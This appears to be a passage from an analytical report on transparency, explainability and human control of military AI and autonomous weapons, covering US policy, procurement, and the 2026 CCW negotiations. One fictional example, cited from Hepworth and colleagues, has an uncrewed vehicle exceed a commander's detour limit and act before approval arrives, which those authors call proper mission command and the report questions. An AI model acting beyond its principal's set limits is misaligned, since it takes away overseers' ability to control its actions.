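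The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, repeats some of the wording of the American rules. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to, and auditable by, their own defence personnel. They also agreed that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Because it only calls for transparency to a state's own personnel, a state could comply fully without disclosing anything to the public or to the victims of an attack.

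The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved a more measurable scheme in 2021. Its standard, IEEE 7001, covers autonomous systems in general and sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers such as lawyers. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a short, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. A buyer can specify a level before a company builds a system, and an assessor can score the finished product.

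The standard also describes transparent information as honest and relevant to the causes of what the system did, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. An assessor would still need experiments like the one with the edited picture of the lorry to check whether a neural network's explanation met that description.

| Rule | Who must understand what | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
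| US "traceable" principle (2020) | "Relevant personnel": the technology, its development and operation | Yes for AI in weapons, through Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators: interface, status and limits. "Relevant personnel": technology and data | Yes, within the Pentagon | Testers, lawyers and, for some weapons, three senior officials |
| NATO principle (2021) | People it does not specify: AI applications | Politically | NATO or its members |
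| UK JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals": systems and their outputs | Yes, within the ministry | Responsible senior officers |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Defence personnel: methods and data. Users and approvers: capabilities and limits | No | Each state, for itself |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Five groups, each with its own levels | Only if a buyer or regulator adopts it | An assessor |

A supplier whose system can't answer its users' questions could fail a level 3 assessment. A requirement for "appropriate" understanding among "relevant" people is harder to fail, because the officials who apply it also decide what those two words mean. The vague wording is useful because one rule has to cover both a radar-guided missile and a network of language models. But it moves the important decisions into test plans and contracts, which the public seldom sees.

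### The rewriting of US policy in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and called for a review every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, so the 2023 directive may no longer be the current policy.

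It is therefore unknown whether the transparency clauses will remain. The new version must be consistent with the memorandum, which requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum's public text does not contain the words "explainable", "transparent" or "traceable", but it does not order the Pentagon to remove the clauses either. It also provides for a classified annex.

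The memorandum's definition of controllability suggests which rules might survive. Under that definition, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This requires feedback on status and a way to switch the system off, so the rules on interfaces fit the new policy well. The case for keeping "explainable by relevant personnel" is weaker, because an operator can stop a drone without knowing why its network chose a target. The memorandum also sets reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability as the research priorities for government agencies.

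By then, the military had revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Officials approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to the Bloomberg story republished by NDTV. The document is unclassified, but the newest edition available to the public is from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

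The human would then be "on the loop", supervising the system rather than approving each action, and the display would matter much more. According to the doctrine, AI is also expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave the supervisor less time to read the display.

The same document warns that forces must take care not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix describes automation as no replacement for human thinking. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. The chapter concerns the future, so it is not evidence that US forces already let AI start attacks.

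The Pentagon's public statements suggest tighter rules than Directive 3000.09 contains. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. But the 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

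The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Operators therefore have a strong interest in good records. For example, the operator who approved the attack on the lorry would want a log showing that the screen displayed a cropped picture and a caption about a gun barrel.

Congress has considered requiring such records by law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require autonomous weapons to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data and to record "target selection data and logic". It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

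A repository could reveal patterns that a single inquiry would miss. A unit whose network mislabelled a lorry might dismiss the error as a freak event, but if six units reported such errors with lorries beside banks, engineers would have a good idea of what to test.

The word "logic" is harder to apply to a neural network. A contractor could argue that the saved weights are the logic because they determine every output, but no investigator can read them. Another might supply a written explanation for each target, which would be readable but might not reflect how the network produced its output. The records would be useful in an inquiry only if they included enough to rerun the decision.

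The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the bill's prospects were uncertain.

### From principles to contracts

An investigator can replay an engagement only if the armed force has the network's weights, its training records and the software to run it. The company that developed the network may own all of these. The force is best placed to ask for them before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

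Procurement is the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance, according to a notice by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster, in a report it presented to diplomats in Geneva in March 2026. SIPRI argues that states should use the same changes to implement their legal obligations and their promises about responsible AI. An army rewriting its standard contract to save six months, for instance, could also add a clause on logs.

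Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for such provisions in US guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the process the Pentagon requires for programs consisting mainly of software. They invented two programs, one with AI and one with conventional software, and followed both through the planning documents and decisions the process requires. At each step, they judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI program needs.

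The guidance worked well for delivering software in small steps and for general cybersecurity. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with performance that declines as conditions change. Supplementary documents cover some of this material, but each program office has to find it and decide how to apply it. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices depend on inconsistent local interpretation. Two offices buying similar target-recognition software could therefore ask for very different records, and one might not ask for the training data at all.

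The researchers propose an AI-specific branch of the process and changes to the documents programs must already produce. They also discuss an AI "bill of materials", which would list a model's datasets and training settings the way a parts list describes a vehicle. Their study covers guidance in force in November 2025 and an imaginary program. It is good evidence of what officials must work out for themselves, but it can't show how often real contracts omit the records.

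A later Pentagon instruction, which took effect on September 8, 2026, fills a small part of the gap. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must now record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If a language model wrote part of a missile's guidance code, investigators should be able to find out which model. The requirement concerns the tools used to make the software, so it would not give investigators the picture that the missile's own network analysed before an attack.

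The contract terms the administration has emphasised concern access and control. Liang reports that in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The presidential memorandum requires contract clauses or other measures to stop companies from disabling a military AI system, or materially changing it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's requirement also helps traceability, perhaps unintentionally. If a supplier could quietly replace version 4.2 with version 4.3, a log that recorded only the product's name would not show which version to use in a rerun.

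The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published some evidence of what happens in real programs. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the department had 378 AI projects or uses as of February. The auditors surveyed officials responsible for ten of them, including automatic target recognition.

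KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how four of ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and include real-time monitoring. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, so a few of the gaps may close before anyone uses the systems.

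Ten projects out of 378 are too few to support an estimate for the whole department. The four admissions still matter, because a project's requirements determine what its contractor has to deliver. If the requirements don't include logs or monitoring, adding them later may mean redesigning the system.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told reporters that the tenets are in a memo and lack the status of a department instruction. Officials who ignore them therefore might not be breaking any binding rule, unless they are building a weapon covered by Directive 3000.09.

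The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council where parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

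Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. GAO thinks having enough staff for responsible AI would help the Pentagon adopt the technology faster, partly because troops would trust it more. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The Pentagon agreed, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by October 22.

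## The dispute over explainability in the law of autonomous weapons

National rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bind only the forces that adopt them. International humanitarian law (IHL) binds every side in an armed conflict, but it has no rule requiring soldiers to understand their weapons. It does require them to judge an attack before they launch it, which they can't do without foreseeing its effects. In 2026, diplomats in Geneva disputed how much understanding this takes and whether autonomous weapons must be explainable.

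The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

### From the rules of attack to a duty to anticipate

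Suppose a commander wants to send an autonomous drone to search a valley for two hours and attack anything its network identifies as a tank. Four sets of rules apply to the decision.

| Rule | What it requires | What someone has to anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | What will trigger the drone, and whether a civilian vehicle could |
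| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage | Where the drone might strike, and who could be nearby |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | What could change in two hours, and whether anyone could still recall the drone |
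| Weapons review | Determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances | How the drone behaves in the conditions where the force expects to use it |

These rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Türkiye have not joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

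A soldier with a rifle can make most of these judgements while looking at the target, but the commander has to make them before launching the drone, without knowing what it will strike, where or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders must ensure every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They also have to allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

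This conclusion depends partly on what counts as one attack. Suppose a tank could be in any of 20 places, all equally likely. A strike would harm no civilians in 19 of them, but the other is beside a clinic, where a strike would kill ten people. The expected toll is half a death, which the commander might consider acceptable for destroying a tank. If every possible strike has to be lawful by itself, the commander must ask whether ten deaths would be excessive for one tank. If they would, the search area has to exclude the clinic.

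The ICRC takes the stricter view, counting each time the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. The alternative, treating the whole two-hour operation as one attack, would let a commander offset a terrible outcome in one place against harmless ones elsewhere.

Limits on use can reduce how much the commander has to foresee. The ICRC wants forces to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander activates the weapon and a protected civilian object when the weapon strikes. A tank's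 status is much more stable, so the commander has fewer changes to predict.

### Whether the duty extends to explanation

The rules of attack therefore support a duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, but that duty does not by itself require anyone to know why the drone's network identifies an object as a tank. An artillery crew can meet the same duty without understanding the chemistry of the propellant, because firing tables show where the shells will land and how widely they will scatter.

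The ICRC goes further and argues that using a weapon whose output people can't understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". In its view, such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, so using it would be unlawful even if the commander were careful. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation. It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, in which the drones' reactions to one another can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. People could predict the swarm's performance only as a set of probabilities.

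The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban depends on whether its wording uses "or" or "and". In the summary of its paper, the ICRC calls for a treaty to prohibit weapons that "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". Later in the paper, it recommends a ban on those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Read strictly, the first wording covers a weapon only if people can do none of the three, while the second covers it if they fail at even one.

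Suppose the drone has completed 3,000 desert trials without a failure, but its engineers can't identify what its network responds to. People can predict its behaviour in that desert but can't explain it, so the drone would be lawful under the "or" version and banned under the "and" version. The ICRC probably didn't intend this difference, but treaty drafters would have to choose one version.

The ICRC's reasoning better supports the narrower ban. The ICRC objects to opaque weapons because their users can't direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. A commander who can predict the drone's strikes can do both, even if nobody can explain the strikes.

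The argument about swarms is also too broad, because a commander's reliance on probabilities is not itself the legal problem. Artillery crews rely on them too, since shells fired with the same aim land in different places. But the crews know the pattern from earlier firings, and nearly all the shells land within a known distance of the target. A swarm that reacts to its surroundings and to an enemy may not have a known pattern or known bounds, in which case the legal problem is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough.

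Explanation starts to matter legally when a force uses an autonomous weapon outside the conditions in which it was tested. A commander can't predict what a drone will strike in a town from its clean record in the desert. Engineers could find out which features its neural network uses, testers could run new trials in towns, or the commander could limit the weapon to an area with no civilians. Without any of these measures, the commander can't make the judgements the law requires and shouldn't launch the weapon.

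IHL therefore implies that someone must understand how the weapon works to the extent that its effects can't be anticipated in another way. This duty is weaker than a general rule that every autonomous weapon be explainable, but stricter than a rule that any good test record is enough.

### Four words in the Geneva drafts

The expert group's drafts expressed the demand for understanding mainly in the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. Earlier versions used these four concepts, but the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained none of them.

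That text was still fairly demanding. It prohibited using LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out autonomously. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. They were to provide understandable interfaces to promote accountability.

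The text also asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by" testing and by training operators and the chain of command. This odd wording specifies the methods but not who must understand the weapon. A force could therefore do the testing and training without having to show that a particular commander understood the results.

In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for the four concepts to return. Its *Box IV* (2026) argued that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. By July, the concepts were back in the group's draft report.

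| Date | Document | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None of the four by name |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report | All four, for the weapon's operation and functioning |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggestions | All four, with predictability extended to the weapon's effects and "adequate" removed |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Reliability, predictability and traceability, but not explainability |
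| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | That the weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", in the chair's summary |

On 2 September, delegations debated the August wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript, not an official record, so it is a better guide to their arguments than to their exact words. In den Bosch told delegations that some found the terms problematic and others considered them a condition for using LAWS lawfully. He asked delegations to discuss the concepts instead of arguing over whether to delete the paragraph.

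### Why some delegations wanted all four

Pakistan made the most systematic case for the four words. Another part of the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that their determination means little unless the weapon behaves that way reliably. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan thought would be impossible after an attack without traceability and explainability. It described the four concepts as the essential link between human control and accountability.

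The argument for predictability, reliability and traceability is strong. If nobody recorded where a commander sent a drone, which software it carried or what its camera received, investigators can't determine whether the commander acted lawfully.

The argument is weaker for explainability, because many inquiries can manage without an explanation of the system's decision. Suppose the drone's instructions restrict it to open desert, the commander sends it into a town, and it destroys a bus. The log and the instructions are enough to show what the commander did wrong. But suppose the commander followed every instruction and the drone still hit the bus. Investigators would then want to know whether designers or testers had missed a fault they should have found, and would probably need to know what in the picture of the bus had triggered the attack.

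On a related point, Türkiye considered it unsettled which individual is criminally responsible when a weapon chooses and attacks a target without human intervention. In den Bosch replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability. Better records can establish who did what, but they can't settle the law on who is responsible.

In its August working paper, the ICRC linked all four qualities to the bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. In listing what the group had to preserve, it emphasized adequate predictability and reliability when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. This emphasis fits the legal argument because those two qualities most directly affect whether a commander can anticipate a strike.

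Stop Killer Robots treated the four concepts as part of meaningful human control, which it said requires users to understand how a system functions and to limit what it does. In March it had also warned that realistic simulations indicate future behavior only for simpler, deterministic systems. That warning is too sweeping, because repeated trials can also measure how often a complex system fails, though only in the conditions the simulator reproduces.

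Governments supported the concepts to different degrees. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon debate, Peru wanted all four. Mexico welcomed predictability, traceability and explainability, while Ukraine supported predictability and reliability, which it said any responsible user would want. An unpredictable weapon endangers its own side as well as civilians, so armed forces have their own reasons to demand predictability and reliability. They have less reason to keep records that could later incriminate them, which is an argument for making traceability an explicit rule.

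### The objections

The United States objected that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and it wanted every measure for understanding weapons tied to existing rules on attacks. It proposed instead that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with those rules. States would do this by testing how reliable the weapon is, including when it identifies, selects and attacks targets.

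The American objection describes IHL correctly. Soldiers have a duty to comply with the rules, and understanding is a means to that end, but it is still necessary when they can't comply without it. The United States said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, though it opposed a new prohibition based on them. Its proposal resembles Wood's argument for tested performance and has the same weakness in surroundings that the tests didn't cover.

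Delegations also disagreed about testing. In den Bosch had changed the reference to "realistic" simulations because they disputed what the word meant. Mexico, Ukraine and Australia wanted to keep it, while the United Kingdom proposed requiring simulations only when necessary. How closely tests resemble a battle matters more when a text says less about explanation.

Russia complained that nobody had made clear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability as aims but also said the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of explainability, traceability or predictability.

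The terms need definitions, since even specialists use them differently. But vagueness alone is a poor reason to leave a word out of the law of war. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying one tank. Russia also told a meeting the following week that it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions on these weapons, so better definitions might not have won its support for binding rules.

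A representative of Nottingham University proposed definitions the next day, as another United Nations transcript records.

| Term | Proposed meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour |
| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects |
| Predictability | Reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions |
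| Explainability | Understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions |

The definition of traceability is precise enough to write into a contract, but explainability remains the hardest term to define. The proposed definition doesn't mention why an input led to an output, so a supplier might claim to meet it with a thorough test report. Explainability would then add little to predictability. A stricter definition would require a faithful account of what produced each output, which engineers often can't give for a large neural network.

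Türkiye objected that the August draft had dropped "adequately" before "predictable and reliable". It pointed out that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including one that a human operates. Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier, and Pakistan later said that it wasn't seeking absolute predictability.

Türkiye's point supports adding a qualifier, and Türkiye asked for no more than that. For the qualifier, Australia suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. Under that standard, a weapon for use on the open sea could pass with less evidence than one for use near a market, because the commander has fewer possible victims to consider.

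The United Kingdom wanted to drop traceability and mention only explainability. It observed that "traceable" generally means that people can reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs, not that they can trace an attack to a responsible person. Traceability in this sense was closely related to explainability. The United Kingdom also wanted the weapon's behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. This would have specified who needs the explanation, which most rules of this kind do not.

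Merging the terms, however, would have obscured the difference between them. As in the case of the farm lorry, a complete log can make a decision traceable without making it explainable. Conversely, a weapon could calculate an explanation for each strike but store none of them, leaving investigators with nothing to examine. Traceability is also easier to achieve, because engineers know how to save an image and a software version.

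### The last two days

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. It removed "explainable" and kept "traceable", the opposite of what the United Kingdom had suggested. It also restored "adequately" before "reliable", but Türkiye noted that the word no longer applied to "predictable", which had moved to another part of the sentence.

The new draft also weakened the general requirement. States would now have to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "can be understood", rather than that they are understood. A clear manual that no commander has read could satisfy this wording. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that it is difficult to ensure that someone understands something. That is true, although armies routinely test whether pilots understand their aircraft.

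The United States still preferred to delete the subparagraph containing the remaining three words. It said it was willing to work with most of the concepts if the text tied them to compliance with IHL, but that the subparagraph would need much more work. Israel supported deletion and objected particularly to "traceable". It said it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to IHL.

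Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru resisted the deletion. Switzerland asked how a force that couldn't predict a weapon's effects could comply with IHL, for instance when assessing collateral damage. Pakistan and Ireland were willing to link the measures more closely to IHL, so the two sides were closer than the argument over deletion suggests. Several delegations regretted the loss of "explainable", but most concentrated on saving the other words. Peru said it would ask to restore "explainable" if others reopened the list. With time running out, In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for further work.

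The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to In den Bosch. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, probably because delegates officially "stopped the clock" on Friday evening and kept negotiating. UNODA lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### What the adopted report keeps

In den Bosch summarised the report the following week for the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, it describes what counts as a LAWS and affirms that IHL applies. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures on responsibility and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are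 based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

He used none of the four disputed words. "Explainable" was already absent from the draft of 3 September, and the United States and Israel were trying to remove the rest of the subparagraph. His omission of the words is consistent with their having succeeded, but a short summary could also leave out words that remained in the report.

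The requirement he described concerns a weapon's use and effects, not the inner workings of its software, so it is close to the duty of anticipation that IHL already implies. A force could meet it with an opaque drone if tests supported predictions of how the drone would behave in the places where it would fight.

The report's description of LAWS determines which weapons must meet the requirement. In another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of that description before the adoption. Whether a system fits depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A particular formation of tanks picked out by the people planning an attack counts as a specific group of targets. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a general category, such as any tank of a certain model, can still fit the description. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line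 between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

The talks do not cover software that only recommends targets to a human, and neither does the ICRC's legal paper, although explanations may be most useful for such software. It could influence more attacks than LAWS do, yet none of the wording the diplomats disputed would apply to it.

Türkiye stated for the record that the report's elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. On this reading, a state could satisfy the whole report without letting any outsider inspect a weapon's software.

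Austria was disappointed for the opposite reason. It complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. One deletion concerned the manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. Without the deleted text, the report does less to stop a state from building an unpredictable weapon and deciding later whether its use would be lawful.

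### The Review Conference and the two-year mandate

The report recommended that the CCW's member states endorse its elements and decide how to continue. Their Review Conference ended on 21 November after an all-night negotiation. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but the states have not committed to one.

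Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Under the consensus rule, any of those three can block the result in 2028.

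The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee in October. It still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument remained possible.

The expert group now has more time to define the disputed words. If the instrument is voluntary, a state that ignores its wording on understanding won't break any new rule. Commanders will still have to anticipate the effects of their attacks, because that duty comes from existing law. A binding protocol could add duties that IHL doesn't clearly contain, such as keeping a record of every strike.

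China and the United States may also have reached an understanding of their own. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. As Bessent described it, the understanding requires a human to take part in the decision but doesn't cover what that person has to know about the machine.

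## Whether transparency makes human oversight meaningful

A person can take part in a military decision without affecting it. An officer who approves every target a machine proposes takes part in each attack and changes none of them. This is why campaigners and many governments ask for *meaningful* human control, in which people effectively determine the use of force and answer for it. The case that transparency helps to provide such control has three premises:

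1. Oversight is meaningful only if a person can judge what a machine is about to do and change it in time.
2. Nobody can judge the machine's action without understanding what it is doing and why.
3. Transparency supplies that understanding.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that transparency provides something oversight needs. An operator may understand that a drone is about to hit a bus but be unable to stop it because the radio link is down. The premises also leave open whether operators could gain the understanding they need from another source, such as training or test records.

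### Control before launch

A commander who checks that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, then sends a drone to search it for an hour, has made almost all the important decisions before takeoff. Yet a requirement that someone be able to change the machine's action in time seems to rule out any weapon that flies beyond radio range, even one used this way.

Scholars disagree about what human control requires. Some, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be close to the action. They add that being present doesn't guarantee control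 either, for instance if a person's whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

They propose two necessary conditions instead. Under the "tracking" condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a commander wants to attack a building only if no children are inside. The system tracks that reason if it would attack an empty command post but hold off if children were there. Attacking the right building by luck doesn't count. A network that recognises tanks by the banks of earth behind them would also fail, however good its test results.

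The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

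The tracing condition requires the same person to understand a system's dangers and accept responsibility for them. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, but they think commanders are responsible for deciding where to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but believe the drone is accurate everywhere. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the drone is outside meaningful human control even if everyone has followed procedure.

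Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore think Roorda relies too much on existing procedures. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately. Ordering a general to consider all this doesn't ensure that the general will be able to, especially when tired.

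The tracing condition requires understanding, but not necessarily a live display. A page of test results with a warning for the commander about farm vehicles could do more to satisfy it than a heat map shown during the attack. Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty for that reason.

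### Orders in place of supervision

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving oversight further from live supervision. It bases oversight on mission command, in which a commander sets a mission's purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The paper argues that constant supervision is poorly suited to war because an enemy can jam the radio link or attack the system through it, and because waiting for a human gives up the speed that made the machine attractive.

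Devitt had used the same term in 2023 for a related idea, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. In Devitt's version, a commander would approve well-bounded actions in advance for various scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more freedom, because it has to interpret the commander's intent and may pass parts of the task to other machines.

In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes and estimates the travel time, the chance of enemy detection and the chance of a breakdown for each. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If the vehicle leaves that route and adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

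The vehicle soon slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2–3%, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the available detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a report, but it doesn't get through because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working as it should, because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the mission's purpose. But the commander had asked to be consulted at this point, and approval came after the vehicle had acted. The choice is easy to defend when the soldier might die if the vehicle waited, but it would be much harder to defend if the machine were armed and the limit were the edge of its search area. Orders to a weapon have to specify what it does when the link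 fails, and the safest instruction will usually be to stop attacking.

Commanding a machine in this way still requires transparency, but much of it has to come before the mission. Hepworth and colleagues say that the commander needs to know the machine's performance limits before giving it orders, and that the machine should repeat its orders back and give transparent, explainable outputs. They acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines but have not defined what it would mean for a machine to understand its orders.

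Soldiers might misread a machine they know well. For example, a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant may seem to have grown fond of the sergeant, when a quirk in its training makes it favour the most familiar radio beacon, which the sergeant carries. Soldiers who believe the vehicle is attached to the sergeant may be surprised when someone else picks up the beacon and the vehicle follows that person instead.

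A person can oversee a machine "in time" by acting before launch, provided that anything it might do within its limits would be acceptable. Otherwise, someone has to be able to step in after launch.

### Whether knowing the likely effects is enough

People may not need to understand why a machine acts, because they can judge its actions by their likely effects. For example, a commander choosing between two weapons for use in open desert can compare their test records without knowing how either one recognises a tank.

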